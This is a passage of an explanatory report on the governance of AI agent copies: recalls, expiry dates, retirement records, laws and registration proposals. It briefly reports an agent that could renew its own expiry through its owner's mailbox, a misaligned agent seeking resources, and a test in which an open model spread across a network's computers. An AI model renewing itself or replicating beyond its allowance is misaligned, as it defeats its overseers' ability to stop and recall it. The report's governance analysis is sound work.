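An agent can have the same problem with a supplier. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 500 heaters at two o'clock, and at three a technician restores it to its one o'clock state to fix an unrelated fault. The agent's history no longer includes the order, so it may buy another 500, leaving the supplier with two valid orders.

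A restored agent may also rely on an outdated permission. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. An agent restored from an old saved state could make the same mistake weeks after the correction.

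Forbidding rollback would remove a useful way to repair mistakes, and Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks for this purpose. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed storing user accounts, firewall rules and virus signatures separately, where rollback would not affect them. An agent platform could do the same with permissions, spending limits and the list of withdrawn versions, and check them whenever a copy resumes or acts. Garfinkel and Rosenblum also suggested running suspended machines in isolation to check that configuration changes had not broken them. A company could similarly resume an agent with its tools switched off and check which actions it proposes.

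### Recalling a version with 200 live copies and 50 saved states

Suppose the retail group discovers at noon that version 7 of its complaints agent pays refunds without checking whether the parcel is lost. The group's records show 200 live copies and 50 saved states. Copies last half an hour on average, so by Little's law about 400 start every hour.

1. **Block new copies.** The group blocks version 7, including scheduled jobs and any software that requests that version by number. If staff stopped the live copies first and took 15 minutes to block the version, about 100 new ones would start in the meantime.
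2. **Withdraw permission to pay refunds.** This also covers copies missing from the records. If version 8 shares the same identity, it will lose the permission too, unless the payment system can tell the versions apart.
3. **Stop the live copies and check the confirmations.** Suppose 188 confirm. The logs show that seven of the other 12 had already finished, and that five are sub-agents of a crashed supervisor. Staff stop those five through the platform. The payment system then refuses requests from two sessions that were on no list, bringing the number of live copies to 202.
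4. **Lock and sort the saved states.** Thirty belong to finished complaints, and staff can delete them after a waiting period. Fifteen belong to customers still waiting for an answer, and five to an investigation that needs them as evidence.
5. **Record what happened to each one.** The recall is complete when all 202 live copies and 50 saved states have a recorded outcome.

If staff overlooked even one saved state, it could bring back version 7 many times.

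Resuming the 15 open complaints under version 8 replaces the faulty instructions but not the conversation history. If version 7 had written "refund approved" in a conversation, version 8 might pay the refund without checking the parcel. Staff have to review those 15 histories or restart the complaints from the customers' original messages.

### Expiry dates

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each user of its private cloud a personal allowance of five virtual machines and ten processor cores. People on training courses often forgot to delete their machines, which took up cores that could have been used to analyse physics data (CERN, 2018). CERN introduced expiry dates instead of reducing the allowance, because a smaller allowance would have made it harder to run tests that need several machines.

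According to CERN's *VM Expiration*, each personal machine gets a 180-day lease, which its owner can renew any number of times. The owner receives several reminders, and if the lease runs out, the system shuts the machine down and locks it. Under the 2018 procedure, the system deletes the machine a week later. It also looks for expiry dates that people have removed or set far in the future, and restores a reasonable date. MetaCentrum's *Virtual Machine Expiration* describes a similar rule in a Czech research cloud, where a machine eventually shuts down unless its owner keeps cancelling the scheduled shutdown.

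CERN's *Project lifecycle* says that when an owner leaves, shared projects pass automatically to the owner's supervisor. CERN stops personal machines after three months and deletes them after six. Three months would be too long for an agent that could send emails or spend money, so a company should transfer or stop such an agent on the day its owner leaves.

There is some evidence that expiry works. *Advanced features of the CERN OpenStack Cloud* (Castro León, 2019) reports that CERN's expiry policy had recovered 3,000 cores. Slides by Castro León and Trigazis, *Improving Resource availability in CERN Cloud*, put the number of unused machines at 1,000. CERN's cloud had about 39,000 virtual machines and 314,500 cores, so these were about 2.6% of the machines and 1% of the cores. But the policy covered only machines for personal use, testing and development. Personal projects had grown by 1,200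 cores in the year before CERN described the policy, so the 3,000 recovered cores equal two and a half years of growth at that rate.

CERN does not report what share of machines was idle before and after, so its result is hard to compare with the fall from 34% to 8% that Koomey and Taylor measured. Some owners may also have renewed machines they no longer needed, since renewal takes only a click.

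Expiry dates should work for agent designs, deployments and copies that run for weeks. Renewing the retail group's 120 deployments every 180 days would require about 240 decisions a year. Short-lived copies start far too often to renew by hand and need automatic time limits. A person also has to do the renewing, because an agent that can read the mailbox where the reminder arrives might follow the link and renew itself.

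### Quarantine and retirement records

CERN's locked week is a form of quarantine, which gives an owner time to object before deletion. Microsoft used a similar method, known as a scream test, before moving its servers to the cloud. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* reports that staff shut down servers to see who noticed and found that about 15% of all machines were unused, more than they had expected. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* describes a gentler version that gradually restricts what a server can do until its owner responds. This version exempts servers meant to stand idle, such as those kept for disaster recovery.

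A company could quarantine an agent by withdrawing its permission to send messages and make payments, then stopping it and locking its saved state for 30 days. This costs little because a saved conversation takes up little space. But a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that nobody needs an agent than it is for a virtual machine. If the agent supplied sales forecasts to another agent, the second might carry on without them, and nobody would notice until the warehouse ran out of stock. Staff should therefore also check which programs call the agent.

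Deleting a copy can leave data behind. When one of CERN's virtual machines expires, the system detaches any disks that the owner added later and preserves their contents. An agent may also leave files in a shared folder or notes in a memory store that other agents read. Its retirement record should therefore list these as well as its credentials and saved states.

CERN's automation logs which steps succeeded and which failed. Oswal and Cadeddu's system goes further by signing a record of every authorisation decision and linking each entry to earlier ones, so that a customer can check them with independent software. They acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the record, though anyone with an earlier export could detect the change. They also warn that a set of genuine entries may be incomplete. A missing entry in a retirement record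 could mean that nobody stopped that copy.

A retirement record should omit the full conversation, because somebody could use it to restart the agent. The company can store a digest instead and keep any history needed for an investigation under separate access controls.

### How many companies retire agents formally

In the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Controls earlier in an agent's life were more common, with 59% reporting clear documentation of what their agents were for and 68% reviewing the agents' permissions.

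ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and auditing, found in a 2026 poll that only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one. The poll covered AI systems in general, and the 12% excludes organisations whose process was undocumented or not regularly tested.

Prakash and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of formal retirement by simulating healthcare organisations of three sizes. They compared having no governance with several alternatives, including a registry alone and a fuller system that linked decommissioning to credential revocation and audit logs. In the simulations, the fuller system reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance, but about 80% of that benefit disappeared if its adoption stalled. The researchers assumed the probabilities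 of incidents and of detecting them, so these figures are not evidence of what happens in real hospitals.

A company without a formal process may still end most of its copies properly, for example if they all run on one platform that stops each copy after an hour. It would still need a process for the designs, credentials and saved states that outlast the copies.

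## Who is obliged to know how many copies are running

The main AI laws in Europe and California do not require a company to know how many copies of an agent it is running, and neither does official guidance from Singapore or the United States. They call for companies to register systems, keep logs or publish safety plans. A company could do all of this without knowing even roughly how many copies it was running.

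### Europe registers systems

The EU's AI Act has the broadest registration duty. Under Articles 49 and 71, a provider must enter itself and its system in an EU database before marketing or using the system in certain high-risk areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the duty applies even if the provider has concluded that its system is not high-risk. It also says that most agents probably fall outside the listed areas.

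If the retail group builds an agent to screen job applicants, the group makes one entry giving the system's purpose, its provider and the countries where it is available. The entry is the same whether one copy is running or 600. The complaints agent probably needs no entry, since paying refunds is not on the Act's list.

The Act's rules on logs come closer to requiring a count of running copies. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not explicitly require the log to identify each copy. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the log must give the start and end of each use. Anyone with those times could work out how many uses overlapped at a given moment.

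Companies have longer to prepare for these duties than the Act first allowed. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign the EU's code of practice (2025) agree to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that holds a model's unreleased parameters, the numbers that make up its files. The register resembles an inventory of virtual machine images. It would show the retail group's provider where its eight replicas were, but not that 2,400 copies were using them. The duty also ends when a developer publishes the files, after which anyone can store them anywhere. Signing is voluntary, although it gives developers a recognised way to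 show that they comply with the Act.

### California, Singapore and NIST

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. The biggest developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of these models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. These duties may lead a developer to investigate its own agents, but the law doesn't require a count of how many are running. It also doesn't cover a retailer that only uses a model.

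An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down every copy and derivative under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar power over customers with enough computing capacity to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The shutdown requirement would not necessarily have forced developers to know how many copies were running, because a developer that ran all its copies in two data centres could have switched off the chips without counting the copies. The requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and controlled.

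Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to limit what agents can do and to give them identities that can be traced to someone responsible. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), also voluntary, recommends an inventory of AI systems. According to Blycha and colleagues, NIST has since begun work on identity and authorisation for agents.

| Rule or guide | Who is expected to act | What they record or report | Binding? |
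|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, registration | Mainly providers of systems in high-risk areas | Systems and their providers | Yes, from the postponed dates |
| EU AI Act, logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events, and for remote biometric identification the start and end of each use | Yes, from the postponed dates |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Places that hold unreleased model files | Only for signatories |
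| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, risks and incidents | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | Companies that deploy agents | Agent identities and who is responsible | No |
| NIST's framework | Any organisation that uses AI | An inventory of AI systems | No |

### Liability for a copy nobody counted

A company may still be held responsible for a copy it did not know about. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the ruling did not depend on how many conversations the chatbot was having at the time.

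Blycha and colleagues argue that Australian company directors must take reasonable steps to learn about the business, so they ought to know about agents that employees use without approval. They also point out that when a duty depends on what is reasonably practicable, an affordable tool that works well tends to become compulsory. Australian authorities took action against the bank Westpac and the casino operator Crown over inadequate automated transaction monitoring. If software for counting agents became cheap and reliable, a court might consider it negligent not to use it.

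Liability for harm caused by an agent could plausibly create a duty to count copies, but the argument is weak. A court would probably ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions with the agent that caused the harm. If every copy had a half-hour time limit and could pay refunds of no more than $100, the company might satisfy the court without knowing how many were running.

### Why licence audits worked better than advice

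Few general rules require organizations to count their ordinary IT assets either. ISO/IEC 19770, the family of international standards for IT asset management, is voluntary, as is SP 1800-5, NIST's guide for financial firms. US civilian agencies are an exception because CISA ordered them to search their networks for IT assets every week.

Security advice is easy to postpone. A company that ignores the CIS recommendation to keep an inventory is not charged for it, and may never be attacked through a forgotten machine. Under a software licence, however, a company without the required record can owe more money. In the earlier example of IBM's rules, a customer without an approved count had to license 24 more cores, which would cost $24,000 for one server at an assumed $1,000 per core.

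The possibility of an audit also gives customers a reason to keep the record accurate. A company with $500,000 worth of unlicensed copies and a one in five chance of an audit each year has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, so a $40,000 counting tool is worth buying. ISO/IEC 19770-1 reflects this interest in licences. Its first edition, in 2006, dealt with software asset management, and it became a standard for IT assets in general only in 2017.

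There are no good figures on whether companies count copies better under the threat of an audit, and a supplier checks only for its own products.

Providers of hosted models have little reason to audit their customers, because they already measure and charge for usage. An insurer might have more reason to. It could adapt IBM's rule by charging a company for the largest number of copies its accounts could run, unless the company had continuous records of a lower peak. With such records, the retail group might pay for 2,400 copies instead of 3,000. But the insurer would need a way to find copies running outside those accounts. Otherwise, the group could lower its premium by moving agents onto laptops.

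### Corporations run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose eventually requiring AI agents that take significant actions in public to act through a registered algorithmic corporation, owned by people and run by agents. The corporation could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and it would own the computing power its agents use. A national register would record its owners and the cryptographic keys other businesses would use to check its agents' signatures. A check should take a fraction of a second.

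For example, such a corporation might own the goods in a warehouse, an account for buying more, and the computing time for fifty copies of a purchasing agent. If one copy used a valid token to buy stolen goods, the corporation could not argue that the copy had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the copy as a separate actor. Any damages the corporation paid would leave less money to run all fifty copies. The agent in charge would therefore have a reason to choose its helpers carefully and monitor them, and corporations that did this badly would tend to run out of money.

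The proposal gives the corporation an incentive to control its own copies instead of having an outsider count them. This might be enough to compensate victims, but a regulator that wanted to recall a faulty version would still need the corporation to find every copy of it.

Limited liability weakens the incentive. If a corporation with $50,000 caused $2 million of damage, its victims could recover only 2.5% of their losses from its assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally in some cases, such as when a corporation has too little capital, and that lawmakers could remove the protection if it caused problems. They also expect registration and capital costs to discourage agents from creating a new corporation for every copy.

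Another objection is that legal penalties deter people because people fear them, and an AI agent may not. Arbel and colleagues answer that penalties can deter any agent that behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, because losing money would get in its way. This is less convincing for a copy that a fraudster has manipulated, because the copy may be pursuing the fraudster's goal. The scheme could also give a misaligned agent resources that it could later use to do harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that courts could at least see and confiscate a corporation's assets.

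### Copying limits in the authorisation

Blycha and colleagues propose a system that would count copies more directly. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) ties each agent to a responsible person and to a contract that software can read. A component called the legal interlock checks each action against the contract before the agent takes it. Replication clauses in the contract state whether the agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times, and on which models and hosts.

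The retail group could allow its complaints agent 600 copies in two cloud accounts. The interlock would block a request for a 601st copy, or for a copy in a third account. Each copy would get its own entry in the register under the agent that created it, and the system would retire the copy when its task was complete. If every copy ended properly, the number of open entries would equal the number of copies running.

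A limit on each agent would not be enough because its copies could make their own copies, so AULA also sets limits for the whole collection. Agents cannot approve requests from copies they created. When a collection sends more requests than its responsible person can review, the interlock can suspend further copying.

The cost depends on how much work each entry involves. A company that starts 3,000 copies an hour would create about 26 million entries a year, which would cost about $263,000 at one cent each or about $26 million at $1 each. DeepSeek's platform shows that computers can process such volumes, but an AULA entry also has a founding contract and a mandate derived from its parent's, which is a lot of legal detail for a 33-second customer-service conversation.

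The public register would hide the names of the people behind the agents, which the registrar would disclose only as the law allowed, and the contracts would also stay private. However, if outsiders could see how many entries were listed under an agent, a competitor might infer how busy the business was. Registering deployments publicly and recording copies in a private log would reduce both the cost and the exposure, but outsiders could no longer check the number of copies.

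AULA works only if the software that starts agents uses it. A sub-agent created some other way would have no valid credential, so businesses using AULA would refuse to deal with it, but it could still do any work that needed no credential. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their clauses cannot stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto other hardware. They cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made the computers trivial to break into. Copies made by a model spreading this way would not be registered.

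Simulations of how much harm AULA would prevent are still running. The expected reduction is proportional to the share of agents registered, which seems optimistic. If 95% of agents were registered but the other 5% caused half the harm, perfect control of the registered agents would prevent only half the harm. People who intend to commit fraud are also the least likely to register.

### Making identification a condition of business

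Both proposals depend on other businesses to turn unregistered agents away, and some businesses have already started. Blycha and colleagues report that leading banks have begun blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, is more permissive. Reid and colleagues explain that it lets the shop and the banks involved see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase.

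Arbel and colleagues doubt that businesses will check agents thoroughly without a legal duty. Checking costs money and may drive customers away, and a business that avoids asking can later say it did not know. Some businesses prefer anonymous customers because the businesses themselves are breaking the law. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never have the chance to check the agent. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to identify themselves and businesses to verify them, much as banks must verify their customers. A business that failed to verify an agent could share liability for the harm the agent caused.

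A small shop might find this expensive, so the proposal includes a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. To protect privacy, the shop would see that the credential is valid but would not necessarily learn the owner's name, as with a card payment. But the proposal would also create a record of ownership, so the law would have to specify who could look up the owner.

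People buying things for themselves would not need the new credentials, which would give an unregistered agent a reason to pose as a person. The business would then have to tell agents from people, and might end up requiring identification from everyone.

Even universal checks would miss agents that deal with nobody, such as a copy that only reads spreadsheets. An identifier also may not correspond to a single agent. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 accounts per person. If every account had carried its owner's identifier, Moltbook's operators would have known who was responsible for each account, but not how many separate agents were running.

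### Where a company's own duty stops being enough

How much a legal duty to count running agents could achieve depends on who controls them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance according to the rules that all the agents in an interaction share.

In the simplest tier, singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The retail group's 2,400 copies belong here even if an outside company hosts them. The group can require each copy to have an identifier before it gets access to the payment system, and Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers precise enough to distinguish otherwise identical copies. A duty to count would be most reasonable here, because the group can choose the platform, set the rules and discipline employees who evade them. The group can also leave this tier without noticing, for example when a customer uses a personal agent to complain about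 a parcel and the group's agent deals with an agent the group does not control.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. Suppose twenty retailers use pricing agents in one online marketplace. Each retailer has a complete list of its own copies, but the agents learn to raise prices together. No retailer could detect this from its own list, so the marketplace has to monitor all the agents and be able to suspend them. It also needs a shared system of identifiers and logs that participants cannot secretly alter. Without it, a copy could be counted twice, once for the retailer that uses it and once for the software firm that runs it. Their agreement should say which of them has to report it.

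In open environments, agents meet strangers and no authority can set rules for every agent. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but it has no reason to issue them to agents that people run on their own computers. An agent without a lasting identifier can cheat one business and approach the next under a new name. The retail group can refuse to deal with such agents and can limit its own, but requiring it to count everyone else's would be pointless.

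The same limit applies to a copy of the group's agent that somebody has taken to a private computer. The group can withdraw the copy's credentials and report the theft, but it cannot stop the program. Governments could require cloud hosts and payment companies in their own countries to refuse unidentified agents. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will eventually recognise one another's registers, as they already recognise foreign companies. A copy running an open-weight model on a home computer would escape notice until it tried to rent a machine, spend money or deal with a business that checked agents' identities.
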